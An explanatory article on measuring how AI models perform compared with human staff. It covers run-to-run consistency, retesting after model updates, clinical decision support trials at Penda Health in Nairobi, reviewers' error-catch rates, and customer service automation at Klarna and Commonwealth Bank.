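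The template mattered a great deal. On ten datasets, the same model invented answers unrelated to the truth when it had only a plan, a few rows of data and the location of the file. With the full tool, it recovered the true effect in nine. When the model wrote and ran its own code on data based on a real job-training programme, its error was not reliably below 100% of the true effect. The full tool's median error was 19% with one comparison group and 52% with a harder one, although its reviewing step approved almost none of the results from the harder group. Codex 5.2 had also done best when it used a package that people had written. For now, an organisation should probably have its statisticians choose the software and let the model operate it.

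People are much less consistent when the question is looser than in the competition, where everyone estimated the same precisely defined quantity. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) looked at a study in which 29 teams used one dataset to ask whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The answer was yes in 76% of the human analyses and 86% of the AI agents' analyses. The human conclusions were spread fairly evenly, while the agents' fell into two tight clusters, a moderate yes and a weak no. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 AI agents tested six hypotheses about one set of stock-market data and disagreed about as much as human teams had.

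Reviewers can't be relied on to settle such disagreements. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave agents personas with different beliefs, and the agents reached different, often opposite, conclusions from the same data. Yet 78% of the reports won approval from most of the human experts who reviewed them. So Perrett and colleagues' finding that experts vary less applies to well-defined tasks, and may not hold for an analyst whose manager asks "did the campaign work?"

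### The parts of robustness

Variation between attempts is one part of *robustness*, which is how well performance holds up when something other than the task changes. An organisation can measure each part of robustness in its staff as well as in the model.

| What changes | Test for the model | Test for people |
|---|---|---|
| **The run** | Give it the same case several times | Give the same person the case again weeks later, with names and dates altered |
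| **The input** | Reword it, remove a page or blur the scan | Give half the staff the clean version and half the damaged one, and swap them for the next case |
| **The kind of case** | Score rare, costly cases separately | Slip the same cases into the normal queue |
| **The user** | Compare accuracy between groups of customers | Make the same comparison for staff |
| **The version** | Repeat the test after an update | Repeat it after retraining, new rules or high turnover |

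People remember cases, so testing the same person twice on a case requires a delay or a swap, which a model does not need. A noise audit also avoids the memory problem, because it compares colleagues' answers instead of one person's repeated answers.

Small groups need extra test cases. Suppose 50 of 1,000 test claims come from customers who write in a second language, and staff get 91% of those right. The 95% confidence interval extends about eight points either side, so a five-point difference between groups could easily be chance.

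### What repetition does to 90%

Suppose two models each get 90% of answers right. Model A has a 90% chance of being right on every case, independently each time. Model B is always right on 90% of cases and always wrong on the rest. If each handles the same case eight times, the chance that A is right every time is

0.9⁸ ≈ 43%

Suppose models A and B each make about 100 errors on 1,000 cases, an accuracy of about 90%. A single test run can't tell them apart, but a second run on the same cases can. B will make the same 100 errors again, while A will make about 100 errors, only about ten of them on cases it got wrong the first time.

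Only B's failures can be predicted, and only if they have something in common that staff or software can recognise in new cases. If most of its 100 errors are on handwritten forms, for example, the organisation can send handwritten forms to a person. No such rule would help with A, because any case might fail.

A's errors have one advantage, which is that repetition can remove them. If A answers each case three times and the organisation takes the majority answer, it will be right

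0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2% of the time.

Voting does not help B. Real models are somewhere between the two, so an organisation should run its test at least twice before deciding whether to pay for voting or look for a pattern in the failures.

### Research on the reliability of AI agents

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 simulated airline customer service requests. Each model did every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, changed the format of the data and made the software tools fail at random. They asked each model how confident it was and recorded how serious its rule violations were.

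They found that overall reliability had improved only slightly in two years, although accuracy had risen steadily. Models usually performed well despite broken tools, but many did worse when an instruction was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways of attempting a task.

Their measure of consistency separates models like A from models like B. If *p* is the share of runs in which a model succeeds on a task, the task scores (2*p* − 1)², and the model's score is the average over all tasks. A task on which the model always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one on which it succeeds half the time scores about 0. Models with different accuracy can therefore be equally consistent. In Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA*, a table of the team's results, one agent was right 34.7% of the time and another 71.5%, and both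 scored 0.70 for consistency.

On the airline tasks, GPT-5.5 was right 79.5% of the time and scored 0.829 for consistency, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. If its chance of success had been 79.5% on every run of every task, its expected consistency score over five runs would have been only about 0.48. So most of its failures were on the same few tasks, as with model B. Rewording the instructions didn't lower its accuracy. Its stated confidence was less reliable as a sign of failure. Given one success and one failure, its confidence was higher for the success about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

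Rabanser and colleagues tested no people, so their results can't show whether models are less consistent than staff. They suggest that a model that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a good assistant for someone who checks its work, but not a good replacement for that person. They also recommend setting minimum levels of consistency and safety before a system moves from a trial into production.

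### The same model in different products

A model's score also depends on the software around it, which controls what files the model sees, which tools it can use and when it stops. In the test that Lu and colleagues built from company work, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did the same 94 tasks in four commercial products.

| Product | Overall score | Finance and investment tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Code** | 64.41 | 70.35 |
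| **Cursor** | 61.85 | 67.10 |
| **GitHub Copilot** | 61.31 | 62.12 |
| **Codex** (OpenAI's product, not the model above) | 53.45 | 45.99 |

The best product for one model may suit another badly. GPT-5.2 scored 54.91 in GitHub Copilot but only 39.47 in Claude Code.

Lu and colleagues ran the Claude Code combination three times and report an interval of 1.83 points either side. That is one standard deviation between runs, and a true 95% interval for the average of three runs would be about 4.5 points either side. The 11-point gap between Claude Code and Codex is still well beyond that range, but the gaps between the top three products could be due to chance. Opus 4.6 also graded many of the tasks. Its grades may be biased towards its own work, but that wouldn't explain why the same model scored lower in one product than in another.

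An organisation therefore has to test the system it will use, with the same product, instructions, documents and settings. If a bank tests Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and then buys it inside another product, the test result no longer applies, even though the model is the same.

### Retesting after an update

A new version of the model is also a new system, because it may fail on cases that the old version handled well, even if it is better on average. An organisation's safeguards are usually built around the old failures. For example, a firm whose old model misread handwritten forms sends those forms to clerks. If the new model reads handwriting but confuses two similar policy numbers, the clerks will still be checking handwritten forms instead of the forms with those policy numbers.

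Many of the start-ups that Lu and colleagues surveyed had little confidence that updates improved their products, but an organisation that has already run the full comparison can test an update at little expense. The expensive parts were producing the reference answers and having staff answer the same cases, and both sets of answers can be reused. The insurer in the earlier example only has to save its 1,000 claims, the correct departments, the clerks' answers and the old model's answers. It can then run the updated model on the same claims and compare the results claim by claim.

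Suppose the old version got 930 right and the new one gets 940. The new version has fixed 40 errors and introduced 30. McNemar's test gives

(40 − 30)² ÷ (40 + 30) ≈ 1.4

which is well below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level, so the improvement may be luck. The 30 new errors deserve more attention than the extra point of accuracy, because some could be expensive. The insurer should also run the old version a second time. If about 70 results change even without an update, most of the difference between versions is ordinary variation between runs.

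The new version must also meet the original rule for comparison with the clerks, including the limit on the cost of errors. The insurer can check this from the saved answers without asking any clerk to route a claim. At the same time, it should rerun the separate sets of court papers and other costly cases, along with a few dozen reworded or damaged claims.

This works best if the insurer controls when updates happen. If the supplier allows it, the insurer can stay on a fixed version and switch only after the new one passes. The insurer can also run the saved claims every week or month when the supplier changes the model without notice, and look for sudden changes, as Bing does with its fixed set of searches.

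The saved claims gradually become less useful as a test, because engineers fit the instructions to them and the business changes. The insurer could replace 100 of the 1,000 claims with recent ones each quarter. This would take its two senior handlers about ten hours in total, plus the time clerks usually take to route 100 claims.

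## Clinics in Nairobi: staff measured with and without the model

Many organisations use a model to help their staff, who still make the final decision. They need to compare how staff perform with and without the model, because a score for the model alone doesn't show how well people will use its advice. Mercor planned a comparison like this for its accountants, then dropped it. Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, carried one out during real patient visits in 2025.

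### A second opinion on every visit

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer instead of a doctor. Clinical officers have three years of academic training and a one-year internship, and they type their notes into an electronic record during the visit. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read the record each time an officer finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines. It then shows one of three signals:

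- **Green:** a tick, meaning no concerns.
- **Yellow:** a bell that the officer can open or ignore.
- **Red:** a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, though the officer can still leave the decision unchanged.

In an earlier version, officers had to press a button to get advice, and they used it in only about 60% of visits.

One officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her detect an infant's heart defect that she would have missed "on any other day". A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Penda needed a comparison group to find out how often the tool makes such a difference.

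### How the study compared officers

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda randomly gave the tool to about half of the officers at each of 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Clinics serve different kinds of patients, so splitting the staff within each clinic made the comparison fairer than giving the tool to some clinics and not others. 57 officers had the tool and 49 did not. The paper gives a total of 39,849 visits, but its figures for the two groups, 20,589 and 18,990, add up to 39,579.

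AI Consult also ran silently for the officers without access, so Penda could see which alerts they would have received.

A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits from the written records. They knew nothing about the tool or the study. They scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. The main results cover visits from 1 March onward, after officers had a month to get used to the tool.

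| Part of the visit | Relative fall in error rate with the tool | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| **History and examination** | 31.8% | 21.9% to 40.5% |
| **Tests** | 10.3% | 1.0% to 18.8% |
| **Diagnosis** | 16.0% | 6.9% to 24.2% |
| **Treatment** | 12.7% | 6.8% to 18.3% |

The published figures imply that the physicians found diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% without it and 49% with it.

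Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). Because the physicians did not know which group each visit came from, random mistakes in their ratings would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one.

A more serious problem is that the physicians saw only the notes, so they couldn't tell whether an officer had forgotten to ask about a cough or had asked and not written it down. By the end of the study, officers with the tool were writing about 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 for the others. Some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may therefore be better note-taking.

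Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models rate the notes. Treatment errors fell by 21.5% in GPT-4.1's ratings and 19.1% in o3's, both well above the 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. Notes that one OpenAI model rated well may also have been more likely to get good ratings from the others, so the physicians' figure is safer to rely on.

OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physicians, took part in the analysis and employed seven of the 18 authors. Blinding protected the ratings from this conflict of interest, but not the choice of what to analyse and emphasise.

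### Getting officers to act on the alerts

In the first month, the tool made little difference. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. This rate started at 35% to 40% in both groups, although only one group could see the alerts. Treatment errors fell by 4.3% that month and diagnostic errors by 6.4%, but neither result was clearly different from zero.

Penda's staff watched officers at work and found several reasons why alerts went unresolved. The software had become slow because so many people were using it at once, so engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Some officers wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, too late for an alert to be useful. Penda coached them to write during the visit, appointed respected colleagues to promote the tool, and told each officer how their rate of unresolved alerts compared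 with everyone else's. The rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

The main result therefore reflects the combined effect of the tool and the coaching. A clinic that installed the same software without coaching might get only the first month's result.

Officers with the tool also started to make fewer mistakes before any alert appeared. The share of their visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group. They may have become better clinicians or learned to write notes that the tool wouldn't flag. Either way, the officers had changed, so Penda could no longer measure its original baseline by switching the tool off for them.

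Visits also took longer with the tool, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. Penda has over 1,000 visits a day, so an extra 3.4 minutes on each would add about 57 hours of officers' time daily.

### What happened to the patients

Penda phones patients eight days after a visit. In the study, 3.8% of those seen by officers with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those seen by officers without it. The difference was not statistically significant, and fewer than 40% of patients answered.

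Patients' reports can be a poor guide to the quality of care. Patients who, in a physician's judgment, had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Some patients apparently wanted medicines they didn't need, so a clinic that judged its officers by how many patients went elsewhere could reward unnecessary prescriptions.

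Days after the first study ended, researchers began a trial at Penda that focused on patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or being harmed by a missed diagnosis. Physicians who did not know which officers had the tool decided which cases counted as treatment failures.

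Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without. But the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At one clinic, 585 of the 675 patients saw an officer without the tool. After allowing for differences between clinics and between officers, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial does not establish that the tool helped patients.

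The trial was designed to detect a drop in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. That was a large effect to expect from software that gives advice, since most patients at a primary care clinic recover anyway. Agweyu and colleagues consider a large benefit unlikely but can't rule out a small one. They cite calculations that a trial could need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on rare events such as hospital admissions.

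Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits did find better notes, diagnoses and treatment plans in the group with the tool, much as in the first study. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) puts this finding in its headline. The experts again judged what officers had written, so the doubt about note-taking remains.

The trial gave officers no extra incentive to follow the advice. Experts rated 92% of 1,000 red alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. If they had followed it more fully, the benefit might have been clearer, but they would also have followed some of the bad advice.

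The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for building the tool but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two authors hold stock options in Penda.

After the first study, Korom told Time that Penda probably wouldn't want its clinicians to be "completely without this". That seems reasonable given the evidence from both studies. The model costs about four cents per patient, the median visit in the trial took 11 minutes in both groups, and the reviewers found no harm caused by the tool. But a clinic would have no good evidence for expecting visibly healthier patients within two weeks.

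### When people do worse than the model alone

Neither study tested the model alone, and it couldn't have examined a patient by itself. For office work such as routing claims, an organisation could often use the model alone. In those cases it needs three scores: staff alone, the model alone, and the two together.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments that reported the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They measured differences with *Hedges' g*, which divides the gap between two average scores by the typical spread of individual scores. If individual scores typically vary from the average by 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a gap of five points.

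On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54).

Two tasks from one of the experiments show the difference.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
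| **Spotting fake hotel reviews** | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| **Identifying birds** | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. On the hotel reviews, people were barely better than chance, so they probably often overruled the AI when it was right. A company that compared only its staff's scores with and without the AI would see a 14-point gain on this task and might not notice that the AI alone would have scored four points higher than staff using it.

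Most of these experiments predate the wide use of language models, but newer ones show the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most of the studies did not test the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

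People and AI together tended to do better when they handled different parts of a task, though this may reflect other differences between the experiments. This finding fits the Bureau of Labor Statistics' approach of giving staff only the injury reports that its program is unsure about.

### Why checking has to be measured

Organisations often treat having a person check the model's output as sufficient. This assumes that the person will find the errors, and an organisation can test that assumption like any other claim about accuracy.

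Suppose a model handles 10,000 cases and gets 5% of them wrong. Reviewers correct 60% of its errors, but they also change 1% of its right answers to wrong ones.

- The model makes 500 errors. Reviewers correct 300 and miss 200.
- The model gets 9,500 cases right. Reviewers spoil 95 of them.

That leaves 295 wrong answers, or about 3%. Review has removed about two-fifths of the errors, not 60%. The new process is a large improvement if staff working without the model get 9% wrong, but it is worse than working without the model if they get only 2% wrong, even though a person has checked every answer.

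In general, if the model's error rate is *e*, reviewers catch a share *c* of its errors and they spoil a share *s* of its right answers, then

final error rate = *e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *s*

The same reviewers can make a better model worse. If a new version is wrong on only 1% of cases, they will leave 40 of its 100 errors and spoil 99 right answers, which makes 139 errors in total. Review reduces errors only when the model's error rate is above

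*s* ÷ (*s* + *c*) = 0.01 ÷ 0.61 ≈ 1.6%

This may partly explain why Vaccaro and colleagues found losses when the AI was stronger than the human. Below 1.6%, review could still be worthwhile if the errors it catches are much more serious than the ones it adds.

### Planting known errors

To measure *c* and *s*, an organisation can take model outputs with known right answers, put errors into some of them, and mix them into the reviewers' normal work. It then counts how many planted errors the reviewers correct and how many right answers they make wrong. Someone has to intercept the test cases afterwards so that no planted error reaches a customer or patient.

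The best errors to plant are ones the model made in earlier tests, since invented errors may be easier to spot. Some planted errors should be omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which were pieces of information that Litvak had deleted. Litvak did not count false alarms, so a system could have caught more errors by objecting to more things.

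Tests should give reviewers their usual amount of time. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer that could look up one line of a financial statement caught 32% of planted errors. With three lookups it caught 48%, and with nine it caught them all. People may not improve in the same way, but a catch rate measured on a quiet afternoon probably overstates what reviewers achieve with a full queue.

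Planted errors should also be rare, because reviewers who find one on every page will start looking harder. But the test needs many of them in total to measure the catch rate precisely. If reviewers catch 30 out of 50, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 46% to 74%. If they catch 240 out of 400, it runs from about 55% to 65%. An organisation can plant 400 errors over several months and still keep them rare.

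### How many errors reviewers catch

Biro and colleagues (2025) used this design with 20 primary care doctors. The doctors edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Medical Economics reports that at least 65% of the doctors missed each error and only one doctor caught all four. If the reviewers in the example above caught 35% of errors instead of 60%, they would leave 4.2% of cases wrong, and checking would lose most of its benefit.

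Training may not stop doctors from being misled by faulty AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six fictional patients and could choose to consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six suggestions. These doctors put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. If the three sound suggestions were equally useful to both groups, the faulty ones must have lowered accuracy by about 29 percentage points on the cases where they appeared. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show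 whether faulty advice was worse than none.

Reviewers can also notice an error and still give the wrong answer. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 people with teaching experience score educational videos on their own, then showed them AI scores, some of them deliberately wrong. They told the raters to verify the scores and not copy them. The raters caught 44% of the planted errors, more often the large ones, and wrongly objected to 10% of the sound scores. But they didn't always change their rating after spotting an error. An organisation should therefore count correct final answers as well as objections.

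Checking worked better in an emergency department study, *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*. One AI draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied, and all but the least experienced of the six doctors deleted this error. However, one error is too few to estimate how often doctors catch them. The drafts also left out information in six cases, but when the same doctors wrote those notes by hand, they left out the same information 58% of the time. Without that human baseline, the omissions would have looked like a weakness of the model.

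Reviewers differ in ability too, and some tasks depend on a skill that people can't easily judge in themselves. When police use face recognition, software often proposes a match and a person decides whether to accept it. *The influence of face recognition ability and race* (Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues, 2026) compared six face-recognition systems with nearly 4,000 people, who also took a standard face-recognition test. Their ability varied widely, and the University of Notre Dame's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?* reports that better recognisers matched the systems' judgments at least 15% more often. In CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026), Dobolyi said that the average person may be no better than a particular model, and that organisations need to measure reviewers' ability as they would a model's.

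The study measured how much people and software agreed about which faces look alike, not how many false matches people caught. It gives good reason to test each reviewer, but a police force shouldn't simply pick those who agree most with the software. Reviewers whose judgments closely match the software's may be fooled by the same lookalikes, and the force could find out only by giving its reviewers matches it knows are false.

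## Customer service: when the comparison left out part of the job

Penda's clinical officers saw every patient themselves, with or without the model's advice. In customer service, a model often deals with the customer alone, and staff get the enquiries it can't handle. The model and the staff are then scored on different enquiries, so a company that compares their scores may not know which would do the whole job better.

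### What Klarna published in 2024

Klarna is a Swedish bank that lets shoppers pay later or in instalments. In February 2024 it announced the first month's results of a customer service assistant built on OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Klarna* gives the figures.

| Measure | Klarna's result |
|---|---|
| **Volume** | 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of its customer service chats |
| **Equivalent staff** | 700 full-time agents |
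| **Time to resolve an enquiry** | Under 2 minutes, compared with 11 previously |
| **Repeat enquiries** | Down 25% |
| **Customer satisfaction** | On par with human agents |

Klarna attributed the drop in repeat enquiries to the assistant being more accurate. The Decoder then reported that the error rate had fallen by 25%, which is a different claim. Some customers don't come back because the first answer was right, and others because they gave up. Klarna did not include a count of errors in these results.

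The times are also hard to interpret. If each of the 2.3 million chats would have taken an agent 11 minutes, the total would be about 420,000 hours, or 600 hours a month for each of the 700 agents, which is more than anyone works. Agents may have handled several chats at once, or the 11 minutes may include waiting. The assistant may also have received mostly short, easy questions, which agents would have answered in less than 11 minutes too.

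### Lower quality, steady satisfaction

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in how the company organised customer service, and that the result was "lower quality". He wanted customers always to be able to talk to a person. The Star reprinted the interview as *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025).

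Reporters claimed more than Klarna's chief executive had said. Fortune (2025) took him to mean that chatbots are not as good as people at some jobs, but in the quoted remarks he blamed the focus on cost. Bloomberg's statement that cost-cutting had "gone too far" was a paraphrase, and an updated version of the article, *Klarna Slows AI-Driven Job Cuts With Call for Real People* (2025), limited it to cost-cutting in customer service.

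The change began with a two-person pilot of remote, flexible customer service jobs, which Klarna hoped would eventually replace the few thousand agents it hired through other companies. Siemiatkowski still expected the workforce to shrink from 3,000 to about 2,500 within a year. A spokesperson told Fortune that Klarna was still not replacing employees who left, apart from hiring freelance service agents.

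Later that month, Klarna reported that customer satisfaction had remained steady since it introduced the assistant. Over two years, its customer service costs had fallen from $0.32 to $0.19 per transaction, according to CX Dive (2025). Quality can fall while the satisfaction score holds steady if the score misses some customers or problems. Klarna's *Annual Report 2025* describes a survey in which customers who have contacted first-line support by phone or chat report whether the company resolved their problem and how satisfied they were. Specialist teams handle the more complex or serious complaints, so the people with the worst problems may have little effect on the score. But Siemiatkowski gave no measurement of the lower quality, and he may have been describing an impression.

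In September 2025 he told Reuters that Klarna had "over indexed" on cutting costs with AI and had spent six months trying to "course correct". Reuters published the remarks in *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025) as Klarna listed its shares in New York. He said investors would look for growth and consider what Klarna offered its customers, so he had a reason to talk about service whether or not it had got worse.

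### Klarna in late 2026

Klarna has kept the assistant. In November 2025 it said the assistant did the work of 853 agents, up 22% from the original 700, and had saved about $60 million (CXM, 2025). Klarna's active customers grew by 28% over 2025 (Klarna, 2026), so the assistant's workload probably grew with the business, not because it took over many new kinds of enquiry.

Siemiatkowski has since said in a podcast interview, summarised by CX Dive, that the assistant answers easy questions, such as whether a payment has gone through, while people provide a "VIP experience". Klarna recruits some of these people from among its own customers, and he says satisfaction with them is "through the roof". That can't be compared directly with satisfaction with the assistant, because the two may be getting different enquiries. He expects Klarna to have fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030.

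In November 2026 Klarna gave a small group of users an assistant that also helps with shopping, bookings and returns, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group* (2026). The company does not appear to have published a comparison of its assistant and its staff on the same enquiries.

### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's largest lender, announced that it would cut 45 customer service roles after introducing an AI voice bot. The bank said the bot reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*. Staff told the Finance Sector Union that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, according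 to the union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*.

The bank reversed the decision in August. In a statement quoted in HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*, it said its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and the roles were not redundant. It apologised to the 45 employees and offered them a choice of staying, moving to another job in the bank or leaving. It also began reviewing its internal processes, according to The Market Online. The Market Online reported the rise in calls as a fact, but it is the union's claim.

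Both sides could have been right about the calls. Suppose staff answer 40,000 calls a week. The bot takes over 2,000 of them, but customers start making 3,000 more. The bot has saved staff 2,000 calls, but they now answer 1,000 more than before.

Even without a rise in calls, 2,000 fewer calls a week would be a weak reason to cut 45 jobs. At 38 hours a week, 45 people work 1,710 hours, or 51 minutes for each call saved. If they spent only half their time on calls, each call would still have to last about 26 minutes. That is long for the "simple queries" that, according to Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025), the bank said it was automating. The bank may have had other reasons for choosing 45, but it has since conceded that the assessment was wrong.

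### How a model can match staff by getting the easy enquiries

Julie Geller, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told CX Dive that Klarna had probably kept satisfaction high by giving its assistant the common, simple requests. This is a sensible way to use a model, but it makes the model's average score hard to compare with the staff's.

Suppose a company gets 1,000 enquiries a week, 700 simple and 300 hard. The model answers 600 of the simple ones and staff answer everything else. The table shows how many customers are satisfied.

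| | Simple enquiries | Hard enquiries | All enquiries |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | 480 of 600 (80%) | None | 480 of 600 (80%) |
| **Staff** | 95 of 100 (95%) | 225 of 300 (75%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |

The model is "on par" with staff overall, but 15 points behind them on the only kind of enquiry that both handle. If staff answered all 1,000 enquiries at their current satisfaction rates, they would satisfy 890 customers instead of the current 800. If the model answered all 1,000, and satisfied 80% of customers with simple enquiries but only 40% of those with hard ones, the total would fall to 680.

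A company could notice the drop from 890 to 800 by tracking its overall score over time. Klarna's customer satisfaction stayed steady, which is some evidence that its assistant did not do this kind of damage, as long as the survey reached the same mix of customers before and after the assistant's introduction.

The company can also misjudge how many staff it needs. Suppose a simple enquiry takes an agent 5 minutes and a hard one takes 20. All 1,000 enquiries would take agents 9,500 minutes, but the 600 that the model handles would take only 3,000, or 32% of the work. If the company cut its staff by 60% to match the model's share of enquiries, the remaining agents would have 3,800 minutes for 6,500 minutes of work. Their average handling time would also rise because they would spend nearly all their time on hard enquiries, and a manager might conclude that they had become slower.

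### Mistakes that appear after the survey

A customer who is told that a refund is on its way may give the chat full marks. If the answer was wrong, the customer finds out weeks later, but the survey still records a success. Klarna's loans last about 40 days on average, so if the assistant gave a customer the wrong payment date, the customer could easily have discovered the mistake only after the company announced its first month's results.

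The company can find some of these mistakes through repeat enquiries, but only if it links a later phone call to the earlier chat. A customer who loses trust may use another payment service next time. That lost business would appear in the sales figures months later, mixed up with the effects of changes in prices, advertising and competition.

Ford had a similar problem with quality control, where the cost of a missed design fault may not appear until later recalls and warranty claims. In 2026 Charles Poon, a Ford vice president, said the company had mistakenly believed that its existing design requirements and AI would be enough to produce a high-quality product. FOX 2 Detroit's *Ford AI challenges* reports that Ford hired about 300 veteran engineers, who hold weekly design reviews to find faults before production. Ford later put the number at more than 350 experienced specialists (Fortune,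 2026). Many headlines described them as rehired, but Ford said in a statement in Motor1 that they came "through internal promotions or new talent", and only some were former employees.

Ford then ranked first in the J.D. Power 2026 Initial Quality Study for the first time since 2010. FOX Business' *Ford rehires experienced engineers after AI misses the mark* credits the hiring with helping. That may well be right, but a ranking also depends on how other carmakers perform. Ford's statements refer to AI's "pattern recognition" and do not mention language models, so the case is weak evidence about chatbots.

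### Where the tools held up, and other reasons for hiring people

Illingworth (2026), in *The Work AI Handed Back*, argues that companies like these counted what the automation produced but not the problems their people had been quietly preventing. This fits Commonwealth Bank and Ford fairly well, although neither has published the counts that would prove it. The same article describes a more successful case, IBM's AskHR, which answers 94% of employees' questions to the personnel department. IBM keeps people for the other 6%. However, the 94% includes any questions that AskHR answers wrongly.

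L'Oréal gave AI tools to its customer service advisers and cut the time they spend on a case by 64%, according to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026). An adviser who wanted to issue a discount code used to click through about 15 screens over 10 minutes, and now types a request. Comparing times is reasonable for a task like this, because the customer gets the same code either way. It would be less informative for a complaint, because an adviser can save time by listening less.

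Companies also bring back human agents for reasons other than poor answers from a bot. Siemiatkowski talked about Klarna's brand and wrote that hiring its own agents reduced its dependence on outsourcing, as PYMNTS's *Klarna Promises Customers ‘Human Connection’ Amid AI Adoption* reports. Commonwealth Bank was under pressure from a union and a tribunal case, and the mistake it admitted was about how many staff it needed, not what the bot told customers.

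Surveys of regret have the same ambiguity. Illingworth cites one by the recruitment firm Robert Half, in which 32% of American hiring managers had rehired for a role they cut because of AI. In another, by the software company Orgvue, 39% of business leaders had made people redundant because of AI, and 55% of those, or about a fifth of all the leaders surveyed, admitted making wrong decisions. A manager may rehire because the model gave bad answers, because business grew or because the original cut was too deep, and the percentages don't separate these reasons.

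### What a fair test would need

Penda randomly assigned its clinical officers to work with or without the tool. A customer service department can randomly assign half its customers to the assistant and half to staff when they first make contact, before anyone has judged how hard their enquiry is. It should assign customers instead of single enquiries. Otherwise, someone who gets a wrong answer from the assistant could reach a person the next time and count as a success for the staff.

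Customers the assistant passes to a person should still count in the assistant's group. Suppose the company assigns 1,000 customers to each group. The assistant handles 700 of its customers alone and satisfies 595 of them, or 85%. It passes the other 300 to staff, who satisfy only 180, partly because these customers had to explain everything twice. The assistant's group therefore has 775 satisfied customers, or 77.5%. If the staff's group has 800, or 80%, the staff did better. A company that counted only the chats the assistant finished would compare 85% with 80% and wrongly conclude that the assistant did better.

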